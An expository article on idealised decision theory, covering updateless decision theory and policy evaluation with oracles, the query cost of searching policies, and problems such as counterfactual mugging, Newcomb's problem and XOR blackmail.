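# Agents That Can Ask an Oracle for the Expected Utility of Any Policy

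## Policies, expected utility and oracles

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure how its choices will turn out. Its standard advice is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products, and take the option with the largest total. This advice can be hard to follow because the agent has to work out what each option leads to, and that calculation may be very long or may never end. One way to see what else makes choosing difficult is to imagine an agent that doesn't have to do the calculation. It can name any complete plan of action and immediately learn, without error, how good the plan is on average. The device that gives the answer is called an *oracle*, a term from the theory of computation.

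The idea draws on oracles from logic and on updateless decision theory. Logicians have used oracles since the 1930s to study questions that no computer program can settle. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, evaluates an agent's choices from the standpoint the agent had before it observed anything.

### The value of a policy

*Utility* is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. In their work on idealised decision procedures, Soares and Fallenstein assume for simplicity that some utility function describes the agent's preferences, and most work in this area does the same. In the toy problems, a dollar usually counts as one unit of utility, so the tenth dollar is worth as much as the first.

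The agent passes through a series of steps. At each one it receives an *observation* and takes an *action*. A *history* is the sequence of observations received so far, and a *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every history, including histories that the agent will never meet. The *environment* is the rule that gives the chance of each next observation. If e(o | h, π) stands for the chance that observation o follows history h when the agent's policy is π, then the chance of a complete history of n observations is the product of the chances at each step:

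P(o₁…oₙ | π) = e(o₁ | π) × e(o₂ | o₁, π) × … × e(oₙ | o₁…oₙ₋₁, π)

The *expected utility* of the policy is the sum, over all complete histories h, of the chance of each history times its utility U(h):

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × U(h)

Histories contain no actions, but this loses no information, because a history and a policy together determine what the agent did. The cost of an action can appear in a later observation, such as a bank balance.

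Often the agent does not know which environment it is in. Its *prior* is the probability it assigns to each candidate environment before observing anything. V(π) is the average of the policy's expected utility in each environment, weighted by the prior. These weights stay the same even after the agent makes observations.

This set-up is unusual because e(o | h, π) includes the policy π. In most textbook problems, the next observation depends only on what the agent has seen and done. Here it may depend on the whole policy, including what the agent *would* do in situations that never arise. This happens whenever something in the environment can predict the agent. For example, a lender who judges character well and lends only to people who would repay is responding to what the applicant's policy would do after receiving a loan, before any loan has been made.

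### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov devised the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts decisions reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On heads, it gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. (Nesov's stakes were 100 and 10,000 dollars.) The agent knows this, and Omega now tells it that the coin came up tails.

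Only one history calls for a decision, so there are two policies to compare.

| Policy | Result on tails (chance ½) | Result on heads (chance ½) | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −10 | +100 | ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* sets out the same calculation with Nesov's stakes, which favours paying by 4,950 dollars. Yet an agent that has seen tails and updated its probabilities in the ordinary way now gives heads a probability of zero. For that agent, paying costs 10 dollars, refusing costs nothing, and no action can produce the 100 dollars, so it refuses. An *updateless* agent pays, because it still chooses by expected utility under the prior after making observations.

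In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if it is a rational choice when the options are all the possible plans, and rationally implementable if the agent could rationally follow it at each point of choice. In these terms, the conflict is that for an agent that updates, paying is choosable before the toss but not implementable after it. Philosophers and forum writers still dispute which standpoint should take priority.

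Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor for this result to hold. If Omega predicts correctly with probability p, a payer gets the 100 dollars on heads with probability p, and a refuser gets it, by Omega's mistake, with probability 1 − p. Their expected utilities are then 50p − 5 and 50 − 50p, so the payer's is higher whenever p is above 0.55.

A policy can also change how likely the agent is to face a choice. In another standard problem, a house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost 10,000 dollars to remove. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by sending 100 dollars. An owner whose policy is to pay gets the letter only when there are no termites, which is 99 per cent of the time, so V(pay) = −99 − 100 = −199. An owner whose policy is to refuse gets it only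 when there are termites, so V(refuse) = −100. A policy of paying makes the letter more likely without reducing the chance of termites. By the same formula, paying is the better policy in counterfactual mugging and refusing is the better policy here.

An "updateless" agent still uses what it sees. A policy is a function of the history, so the agent uses its observations to select which entry of the policy to act on. In an example from Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic score rewards accuracy. Judged from the start, the best policy is to answer with the share of red balls among those that remain: 5/10 at first, 4/9 if the first ball was red, and 3/8 if the second was red too. An agent that updates would give the same answers. Dai adds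 that an agent could approximate them by generating random functions from histories to predictions, computing the average score of each, and keeping the best.

### From single answers to whole policies

That brute-force method evaluates whole policies, but Dai's official rule in 2009 did not. He asked the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, with source code S, which receives an input X and must return an output Y. His rule was to consider, for each possible Y, everything that would follow from the fact that S returns Y on input X. The consequences run through every program that calls S, and through every program that is logically bound to give the same result, which is how Omega's prediction enters the calculation. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula:

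EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E ranges over the ways the programs that the agent cares about might run, and M, the "mathematical intuition", gives the probability of each if the output on X is Y. This rule, UDT 1.0, handles counterfactual mugging because it evaluates the answer "pay" by its effects in both outcomes of the coin flip. But it chooses the answer to one input at a time.

Dai soon found a case where that fails, and *Functional Side Effects*, a later post on the same forum, retells it. Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. A policy specifies a choice for each number, so there are four policies.

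| Policy | Answer on seeing 1 | Answer on seeing 2 | Dollars for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | 0 |
| BB | B | B | 0 |
| AB | A | B | 10 |
| BA | B | A | 10 |

The copy that sees 1 and runs UDT 1.0 needs to know what its choosing A implies about the other copy's choice. If it concludes that the other would also choose A, then by symmetry the other would choose B if it chose B, so both options are worth nothing. If it concludes that the other would choose the opposite, A and B are each worth 10 dollars, and it breaks the tie with some fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which selects A. The copy that sees 2 runs the same code, reasons the same way and also chooses A. Both get nothing, although two of the four policies would have paid 10 dollars.

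UDT 1.0 runs into trouble because it tries to calculate the expected utility of a single answer, which is not a definite number until something settles the other answer. "A on seeing 1" is worth 10 dollars if the policy gives B on 2, and zero if it gives A on 2. UDT 1.0 can work if it is given suitable beliefs, for instance that the copy with number 2 will choose B whatever happens. The copy with number 1 then picks A, and the copy with number 2, given the matching belief, picks B, which produces the pair AB. But whoever supplies those beliefs has already solved the problem and put the solution into M.

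Breaking ties more cleverly does not help in general either, because improving each answer separately can stop at a pair that is not the best one. If AB brings each copy 20 dollars and BA still brings 10, copies that expect BA will stay with it. The first does best with B when the second answers A, and the second does best with A when the first answers B. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither copy can gain by changing only its own answer.

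Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole table of answers at once. McAllister writes f for a mapping from inputs to outputs, which is a policy under another name, and gives its value as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent first finds the mapping f* with the highest value, without using its input X, and then looks up f*(X). In the original game, AB and BA tie at 10 dollars. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way. If they select AB, the first copy answers A and the second answers B. With the altered payoffs, AB is worth more than BA, so both copies select it.

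*Functional Side Effects* objects to the repair because, under UDT 1.1, a copy that has already seen the number 1 acts as though it had complete control over what the other copy does. The post argues that this may be fair in Dai's example, but that in another problem the two copies might have different utility functions. A reader replied that each copy can store its number unread, choose the mapping, and then look at the number. The reader added that the copies would then agree because they do the same calculation, and that whether to call this control is a matter of language. The exchange ended close to agreement that the rule is sound if "input" covers only what the agent has not yet taken in, and everything it already knows counts as part of its code.

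The reply works because both copies want the same thing. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* states more generally that in any game whose players all share one utility function, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to follow updateless decision theory, and this gives each of them the highest expected utility available. This result covers Dai's coordination game but not the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players value the same outcome differently. It also covers a single agent with a fixed U and a fixed prior, since the "players" are only that agent after different histories.

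### Oracles

Both versions of the theory depend on M, a subroutine that Dai assumed would produce reasonable beliefs about the consequences of an output. He did not claim to know how to build it, and he listed as an open problem how an agent should handle uncertainty about the results of computations it has not finished. Assuming the agent has an oracle removes that problem.

Alan Turing introduced the oracle in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), a few years after showing that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. An oracle is a component that a machine can consult during a computation and that returns, in a single step, an answer no mechanical procedure could produce. Turing declined to say what it was, except that it "cannot be a machine". *Alan Turing*, an article on his thought, presents the oracle as a mathematical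 tool that lets logicians ask what is computable *relative to* a given supply of answers, rather than outright.

A *halting oracle*, for example, determines whether any given ordinary program ever stops. To find out whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, an unsolved problem in arithmetic, one writes a program that checks the even numbers in turn and stops at the first exception, then consults the oracle instead of running the program. If the answer is that the program never stops, the conjecture is true. Wolfram Science's *Oracles [for universal systems]* describes how an oracle for the halting of a single universal system, one that can imitate every other program, also works for all the programs it imitates, once the user has translated the question.

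The oracle answers only one class of question, so the user has to do the translation and everything else. Oracles are useful in theory because a theorist can assume that one kind of question takes no work to answer, leave the rest of the problem as hard as before, and find out how much of the difficulty lay in that question.

The natural oracle for a decision-maker is a *value oracle*, which takes a description of any policy π and returns its expected utility, V(π). It fills the role of M, the mathematical intuition in UDT 1.1, but its answers are certain. In counterfactual mugging, the agent needs only two queries, which return 45 and 0. In the game of the two copies, four queries fill in the table. The oracle only evaluates policies, so the agent must still search for the best one, which takes further computation. The idealisation ignores that computation and assumes that the agent can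 query any policy and then follows the one with the highest value.

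## What the agent must still do when every answer is free

The amount of searching that remains for the agent depends on the number of policies and on the kind of question the oracle accepts.

### Four kinds of oracle

A *comparison oracle* takes two policies and returns the one with the higher expected utility, or reports a tie. A value oracle takes one policy π and returns V(π). An *existence oracle* takes a number t and the beginning of a policy (a list of actions for some of the histories). It returns yes if some way of filling in the remaining actions gives a policy worth at least t. A *naming oracle* takes no input and returns a policy with the highest value.

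An agent with a value oracle can compare two policies by asking for the value of each. An existence oracle, which answers whether any policy with a given beginning reaches a given value, can replace a value oracle because the beginning may be a complete policy π. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the agent asks whether π reaches ½, then ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty questions determine V(π) to within a millionth. With an empty beginning, the same halving finds the highest value that any policy reaches, and the agent can then build a policy with that value by choosing the action for one history at a time.

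The naming oracle comes last because it leaves the agent the least work, although it gives less information than an existence oracle does. It identifies the best policy but does not give that policy's expected utility or its margin over the others. The table compares the four oracles in a problem with seven histories and two actions, which has 2⁷ = 128 policies.

| Oracle | Question | Work left to the agent | Queries for 128 policies |
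|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Is π better than π′? | Compare each policy with the best so far | 127 |
| Value | What is V(π)? | Go through the policies and keep the best | 128 |
| Existence | Does any policy with this beginning reach t? | Find the highest t, then fill in the actions | 27, to within a millionth |
| Naming | Which policy is best? | Look up the action for each history | 1 |

Comparisons are often easier to obtain than numerical scores. In *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025), Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues give the examples of crowdsourcing and recommendation systems, where people can usually choose between two options but struggle to score either one. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), a paper on agents that model one another, also uses an oracle to find the better of two actions, and lets the agent choose at random when they tie.

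A comparison oracle does not reveal the size of a difference, and without that information some tasks can be impossible. In an example from Cohen-Addad and colleagues, the task is to reconstruct a network by asking about ways of dividing its points into two groups. If each answer gives the number of links that cross a division, three answers are enough to tell whether two given points are linked. But if the answers only compare two divisions, three points that are all linked look the same as three points with no links, because all the divisions tie in both networks.

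### The loop and its length

With a value oracle and a finite set of policies, the agent can proceed as follows.

1. Put the policies in a fixed order.
2. Ask for the value of the first one, and store the policy with its value.
3. For each later policy π, ask for V(π). If it is higher than the stored value, store π and V(π) instead.
4. After the last policy, call the stored one π*. From then on, after each history h, take the action π*(h).

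Finding the best of N policies by asking about each one takes N queries. No published work seems to study an agent with a value oracle as a separately named model, but *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) comes closest to stating it. The paper describes a version of updateless decision theory that goes through all the available policies, records the expected utility of each and returns the best. For Soares and Fallenstein, the hard part is working out what would follow if the agent's algorithm selected a policy π, which a value oracle does for the agent. They assume a finite set of policies and do not count the computation needed to go through it.

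Soares and Fallenstein's second version uses yes-or-no answers. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks each policy for a formal proof that selecting it leads to that outcome, and returns the first policy that has one. In one of their examples, a researcher who can predict the agent perfectly considers releasing a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The possible outcomes, in millions, are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure first looks for a proof that paying leads to 0, but none exists. It then finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, so it returns "refuse" after two tests. Each test needs a halting oracle, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. Soares and Fallenstein consider this forgivable because the procedure is a definition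 of choosing the best policy, and nobody needs to run it.

The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of actions. Suppose the agent acts n times, choosing between two actions each time and receiving one of two observations after each action. A policy must specify an action for every possible history of 0 to n − 1 observations. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 such histories, and two choices at each give 2 to the power 2ⁿ − 1 policies.

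| Actions taken (n) | Histories | Policies | Time at a billion queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | Under a microsecond |
| 5 | 31 | About 2.1 billion | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | About 9 × 10¹⁸ | 292 years |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ years |

The number of policies also depends on what information a policy may use. *Sequential Decisions*, a textbook section, describes an agent that may receive a report of a fire, decides whether to check for smoke, and then decides whether to call for help. It counts 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 policies, because the second decision may depend on the report, on whether the agent checked, and on whether it saw smoke. If policies may depend only on observations, the second decision has to cover four cases instead of eight, because the agent's policy and the report already determine whether it checked. There are then 4 × 2⁴ = 64 policies.

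### One good policy among N

In some environments, no answer gives any hint of where the best policy is, so a method that tried to start with the most promising policies couldn't identify them. Because e(o | h, π) may depend on the whole policy, an environment can give the policies any values. Take any function f that assigns each policy a number between 0 and 1. Let the last observation be "win" with probability f(π) and "lose" otherwise, and let a win have utility 1 and a loss utility 0. Then V(π) = f(π).

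One such environment rewards a single complete plan. An agent wins if its policy matches the plan at every history, including those that never occur, and loses otherwise. If the plan is equally likely to be any of the N policies, an agent that makes q queries finds it with probability at most q/N, however it searches.

To prove this, we first take a method that uses no randomness. Every answer is 0 until the method finds the good policy, so until then it goes through a fixed list of policies that does not depend on where the good policy is. It succeeds within q questions only if the good policy is among the first q entries on this list, which has probability at most q/N. A method that uses randomness in effect picks one of these lists at random, so its average chance of success is also at most q/N. At n = 5, a million queries find the good policy less than once in two thousand attempts.

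Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) show in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that, for what they call needle-in-a-haystack functions, any search that never repeats a question takes (N + 1)/2 queries on average. That is 64.5 queries at n = 3. With an existence oracle, the agent can instead ask at each history whether any policy with the actions chosen so far, and action A here, can still reach an expected utility of 1. It writes down A if the answer is yes and B if it is no. At n = 5 this takes 31 queries instead of about a billion.

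V already averages over the environments in the prior, so ordinary uncertainty about the environment is not what makes the agent's search hard. If the prior gave equal weight to N environments that each rewarded a different plan, every policy would be worth 1/N and the agent could follow any of them. The search is hard when the prior favours one environment whose description doesn't make the winning plan obvious. For example, the winning plan might be the one whose actions, written as 0s and 1s, solve a certain long puzzle. The agent would know the puzzle but not the solution. This is *logical uncertainty*, the uncertainty about unfinished computations that Dai listed as an open problem.

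An agent with unlimited computing power could solve the puzzle without using the oracle to search. The bound applies to an agent that learns about V only from the oracle's answers. This is the usual assumption in *black-box optimisation*, the study of finding the maximum or minimum of an unknown function by asking for its values. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) defines *query complexity* as the number of queries needed to reach a given accuracy, and allows unlimited computation between them. It warns that this count could in principle be a poor guide to how much computation a method needs.

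The "No Free Lunch" theorems show that, averaged evenly over all functions, no search method does better than random search. A method that moves towards higher values takes as long, on average, to find the maximum as one that moves towards lower values. Everitt and colleagues object that an even average gives most of its weight to functions with no pattern. They give more weight to functions that a short program can compute, halving the weight for every extra bit in the shortest such program. With this weighting, some methods do better than others, and it makes sense to ask the oracle early about policies that are simple to describe.

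The expected number of queries still grows in proportion to the number of policies, even for methods that no computer could carry out. This is because a needle-in-a-haystack function can be described simply, by giving the needle's position and saying that the value is 0 everywhere else. Everitt and colleagues caution that the constant of proportionality may be tiny, on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a method that takes 100 bits to describe, so methods may still differ greatly in practice. At n = 10, though, even that fraction of the policies is about 7 × 10²⁷⁷.

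### What makes search cheap

The search is much shorter if the value of a policy is a sum with one term for each history:

V(π) = Σ w(h, π(h))

Here w(h, a) is the amount that action a contributes at history h. The agent picks any starting policy and asks for its value, then asks for the value of each policy that differs from it at one history. Every change that raises the value belongs in the best policy, whatever the other actions are. The agent needs 2ⁿ queries, which is 8 instead of 128 when n = 3, and 1,024 when n = 10. The urn problem has this form because each prediction earns its own score and does not affect which ball comes next.

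This method can still work when the agent faces a predictor. In two variations on counterfactual mugging, the predictor Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars whichever way a fair coin lands. In the separate version, Omega then gives the agent 100 dollars if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. In the joint version, Omega gives the agent 100 dollars only if the agent's policy is to pay on both sides of the coin.

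| Policy | V(π), separate version | V(π), joint version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse on both sides | 0 | 0 |
| Pay on heads only | 45 | −5 |
| Pay on tails only | 45 | −5 |
| Pay on both sides | 90 | 90 |

An agent could start from the policy of always refusing and change one action at a time, keeping a change only if it raises the policy's value. In the separate version, the first change raises the value to 45 and the second to 90. In the joint version, either change alone loses 5 dollars, so the search stops at 0. Omega predicts the agent in both versions, but the search fails in the joint version because the benefit of paying on one side depends on what the agent would do on the other.

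Changing two actions at once would solve the joint version. With 1,023 histories there are 522,753 pairs to try, which is still practical. But this search would also fail if the reward depended on three actions, and in the environment that rewards one complete plan, all 1,023 actions have to be right together.

If the values add up, the agent can find the best policy using only comparisons. It compares two policies that differ at one history, keeps the better one and moves on to the next history. This no longer works if some policies are forbidden, for instance by a limit on total spending, because changing one action may produce a forbidden policy. Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that roughly m² comparisons are still enough to identify the best permitted solution, however complicated the rules about what is permitted. Here m is the number of separate choices a solution can include, which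 is the number of pairs of a history and an action, or 2,046 at n = 10. The computation between comparisons may still take exponential time, so the agent can have enough information to determine the best policy long before it has worked out which one it is.

Search is also quick if a reasonable share of the policies tie for best. When m of the N policies are best, a random search without repeats takes (N + 1)/(m + 1) queries on average. This helps in deterministic environments that respond only to what the agent actually does. There, each policy produces a single history of n actions, and its instructions for other histories make no difference. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of actions, and each results from the same number of policies, so at least 1/2ⁿ of the policies are best. At n = 10, random search therefore needs at most about 1,024 queries on average. An environment that responds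 to what the agent *would* do at other histories can remove this advantage, because instructions that the agent never carries out may affect the result.

The agent might also need fewer queries if values change gradually. Suppose that changing one action never alters V by more than 0.1, and that the agent will accept any policy within 0.1 of the best. Each query then covers the policy it names and every policy that differs from it by one action. At n = 3 that makes 8 policies, so 16 well-chosen queries cover all 128 without overlap. These 16 policies form a *Hamming code*, a pattern engineers use to correct errors in messages. At n = 10, each query covers 1,024 policies, but the agent still needs about 9 × 10³⁰⁴ queries.

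Allowing the agent to choose its actions at random doesn't remove the problem. A policy then specifies a probability for action A at each history, which makes it a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each history. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, study functions that change gradually on such a space. The number of queries needed to find a point within ε of the maximum, and to certify that it is that close, is nearly proportional to

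∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)ᵈ

Points with low values add little to this integral, because one low answer rules out a wide area around it. Points close to the maximum can each add as much as 1/εᵈ, which is ten million when d = 7 and ε = 0.1. An oracle that returned the slope of V as well as its value would help more. Where the values sum over histories, the agent could learn the better action at every history from one such answer.

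### When there is no best policy

A finite set of policies always has at least one best member, but an infinite set may not. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give the example of an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any pieces she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden. She wants above all to stay, and then to have as much apple as possible. Whatever finite number of pieces she takes, one more would be better.

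Let the pieces be ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on of the apple, and let Eve's utility be the share she eats, or −1 if she is expelled. A value oracle can return numbers as close to 1 as she likes, but never 1. An existence oracle answers yes for every t below 1 and no for t = 1, so she can learn from it that there is no best policy. A naming oracle therefore has nothing to return.

Improving the policy one action at a time fails badly here. Each extra piece raises the value, but the policies approach the policy of taking every piece, which is worth −1. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* examines cases like this, in which a series of apparently sensible choices leads towards a limit much worse than the choices along the way. It finds that agents in these cases can lose money through a series of trades, though their preferences have no obvious defect.

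Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that when no option is best, the question of what to do has no single answer. If utility has a ceiling, Eve can at least come close to it by taking a very large finite number of pieces. If utility has no ceiling, as for someone who may choose any finite lifespan and values every extra year equally, the agent can only rank its options or stop at some arbitrary level.

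An agent that acts forever is still guaranteed to have a best policy if its set of actions is finite and its instructions for histories after the first m actions can together change V only by an amount that shrinks to zero as m grows. The agent can then ignore the later histories and search the finite set of remaining policies for one that is close to the best. If everything after the first m actions can change V by at most 2⁻ᵐ, then m = 7 is enough to come within 0.01 of the best, although that leaves 2¹²⁷ policies to search. Eve's problem violates the condition because her instructions for pieces arbitrarily far down the list determine whether she is expelled.

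Eve also has to stick to her choice. If she plans to stop after a million pieces but can reconsider, the next piece will seem worth taking too. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if she can't bind herself, and is sure that no choice influences later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. An updateless agent avoids this outcome because it keeps following the policy it chose at the start.

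With unbounded utility, V(π) may not be finite. In another of their puzzles, a lottery ticket pays 1 dollar with chance 1/8, 2 dollars with chance 7/32 and 4 dollars with chance 21/128. After that, the prize keeps doubling and the chance falls by a quarter each time, so the expected payment is infinite. The owner can pay a cent to exchange the ticket for a second one, and another cent to exchange that for a third, which turns out to be the original. Each exchange looks favourable whatever the ticket in hand is worth. A value oracle would return infinity both for keeping the ticket and for making the two exchanges, although the exchanges always leave the owner two cents poorer.

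### Approximate answers

Suppose each answer may be wrong by up to ε, and the agent follows the policy π̂ with the highest reported value. The best policy π* has a reported value of at least V(π*) − ε, so π̂ does too. The true value of π̂ is at most ε below its reported value, so V(π̂) ≥ V(π*) − 2ε. In counterfactual mugging, where the two policies have values of 45 and 0, the agent chooses correctly whenever ε is below 22.5.

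If each of the oracle's answers may be wrong by up to ε, faster methods can lose more utility than asking about every policy. When the values add up over histories, a faster method finds the effect of each action by subtracting one answer from another, so each effect may be wrong by up to 2ε. The agent may therefore choose a worse action at every history and lose up to 2ε at each. With 1,023 histories and an ε of 0.001, the total loss can reach about 2.05, whereas asking about every policy would lose at most 0.002.

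Errors also matter when two policies are equally good. In Dai's game of the two copies, AB and BA tie, and the copies must break the tie the same way to succeed. They still do if the oracle's error for a given policy is the same every time. If the error varies between queries, one copy may settle on AB and the other on BA. Both then give the same answer, and neither gets anything.

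## What the oracle's answer assumes

An agent can receive an exact value for every policy, follow the one with the highest value and still do badly, because the values may not describe what happens to an agent that acts on them. V(π) is a reliable guide only if "the expected utility if the agent followed π" means something even for policies the agent won't follow. The calculation also needs a suitable prior, and a policy's effect on the world must not depend on how the agent chose it.

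### Three readings of a query

An agent that asks about 128 policies follows only one of them, so the oracle has to return expected utilities for 127 policies that are never followed. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) compare three ways of interpreting these expected utilities, starting with the case of a single choice. In their model the world has a hidden state s, such as the contents of a closed box, which may influence both the agent's action a and the outcome o.

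On the *input reading*, the environment is a function that takes the action as input. Whoever describes the problem specifies the probability Pₐ(o) of each outcome o under each action a. The expected utility of a is then the sum of Pₐ(o) × U(o) over all outcomes.

On the *conditional reading*, the expected utility of an action is what an observer should expect on learning that the agent takes it. The action counts as evidence about the hidden state:

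P(o | a) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s | a)

On the *causal reading*, the calculation changes the action but leaves everything that led up to it as it was, so the probabilities of the hidden states stay the same:

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s)

Both sums run over the hidden states. *Evidential decision theory* uses the conditional formula, and *causal decision theory* uses the causal one. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To calculate the effect of do(a), one erases the arrows into the action and keeps the arrows out of it.

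The definition of V(π) uses the input reading, and the input is a whole policy, because e(o | h, π) takes π as an argument.

### Newcomb's problem

In *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box or take both. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts the million in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise.

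If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected winnings in dollars are as follows.

| Reading | Closed box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Causal, with an even chance that the closed box is full | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Input, with the prediction depending on the policy | 990,000 | 11,000 |

On the conditional reading, taking one box is strong evidence that the closed box contains the million. On the causal reading, the agent can no longer affect what is in the closed box, so taking both boxes is worth exactly 1,000 dollars more, whatever probability the agent assigns to its being full. Philosophers have never agreed on the answer. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4 per cent of respondents favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

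On the conditional reading, taking one box has higher expected utility than taking both whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Because such a weak predictor is enough, Everitt and colleagues think problems with this structure are common. Their examples include employers judging whether an applicant is trustworthy and parents guessing what their children are about to do.

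A value oracle returns the figures in the last row, so an agent that uses one takes the closed box alone. But this doesn't settle the dispute, since the oracle returns 990,000 only because the description of the environment makes the contents of the box depend on the policy. Someone who thinks the agent should treat the contents as fixed would specify a different function, and the oracle would then return a higher value for taking both boxes. As Everitt and colleagues put it, the input reading needs a specification of the environment that already settles whether to act evidentially, causally or in some other way.

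Two of their variations show what an agent can lose by evaluating one action at a time. In one, the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing. An agent that conditions on its next action refuses to look, because the predictor would foresee that it would take both boxes once it knew the contents. In the other, the agent may pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the prediction has not yet been made, since the contract gives the predictor a reason to fill the box. An agent with a value oracle needs neither precaution. It can ask the oracle about the policy "look, and take only the closed box whatever is there", learn that it is worth as much as not looking, and follow it.

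### XOR blackmail

The termite letter, for which paying had a value of −199 and refusing −100, is known as *XOR blackmail*. "XOR" means "exclusive or", since the letter arrives if the house has termites or the owner would pay, but not both. An owner who conditions on the letter reasons that if they pay, there are no termites and they lose 100 dollars, and if they refuse, there are termites and they lose 10,000, so they pay. Each step is correct, but 99 per cent of owners who reason this way receive the letter, and they receive it because they would pay.

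Soares and Fallenstein use larger sums in a problem with the same structure. An agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who can predict the agent sends it a request for 100 million dollars only if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both. A policy of paying is worth −100.2 million dollars and a policy of refusing −0.6 million. An agent that conditions after the request arrives expects to lose 100 million if it pays and 150 million if it refuses, so it pays.

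The mistake here comes from updating on the letter before comparing the options. An owner who conditioned on a whole policy before any letter arrived would calculate an expected utility of −199 for paying and −100 for refusing, as long as payers and refusers have termites equally often. Conditioning on a policy gives the wrong answer when something outside the agent's control influences which policy the agent has.

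Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with the *toxoplasmosis problem*. A parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them unwell. An agent can stroke a kitten, which would be pleasant and has no effect on whether the agent is infected. Suppose stroking adds 1 unit of utility, infection subtracts 10, and 80 per cent of people who stroke kittens are infected, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. Conditioning on the action gives an expected utility of 1 − 8 = −7 for stroking and −2 for abstaining. If the chance of infection is held fixed, stroking is better by 1.

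In a longer version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that conditions on its whole future policy notices that it would leave a kitten alone if it met one. It takes this as evidence that it is healthy, so it doesn't go to the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next action goes to the doctor.

| Problem | Conditional reading, for the next action | Causal reading, for the next action | Input reading, for the policy |
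|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Toxoplasmosis | Abstain | Stroke | Stroke |

The input reading gives the more profitable answer in all three rows, but this depends largely on how each problem is described. The modeller lets the hidden state depend on the policy in Newcomb's problem but not in the other two.

### Choices of probability zero

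The conditional reading also leaves some expected utilities undefined. The probability of o given a is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of a. If the agent is certain not to take a, this is zero divided by zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this is the normal case for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. An accurate enough description of the agent and its surroundings assigns probability 1 to the action the agent will take and 0 to all the others. An oracle with such a description could return a conditional expected utility only for the policy the agent will follow.

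One remedy is for the model to remain uncertain about the agent's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues require every action to have a positive probability in every hidden state. Their predictor in Newcomb's problem must therefore be fallible, and they accept that the model will disagree with reality, since the agent they describe follows a deterministic policy. The requirement works only over a finite lifetime. If a model treats each instruction in a policy as the toss of a fair coin, a particular policy for seven histories has probability 1/128, and one for infinitely many histories has probability zero.

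Conditioning on an unlikely action can also mislead an agent. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that takes the best action only when cosmic rays have damaged its circuits. Suppose that action A is worth 5, action B is worth 10, and the damage reduces utility by 8. Given that the agent takes B, it is almost certainly damaged, so the expected utility conditional on B is about 2 and the agent takes A. This reasoning confirms the agent's belief that it takes B only when something has gone wrong, because it leads the agent to take A whenever it is working properly.

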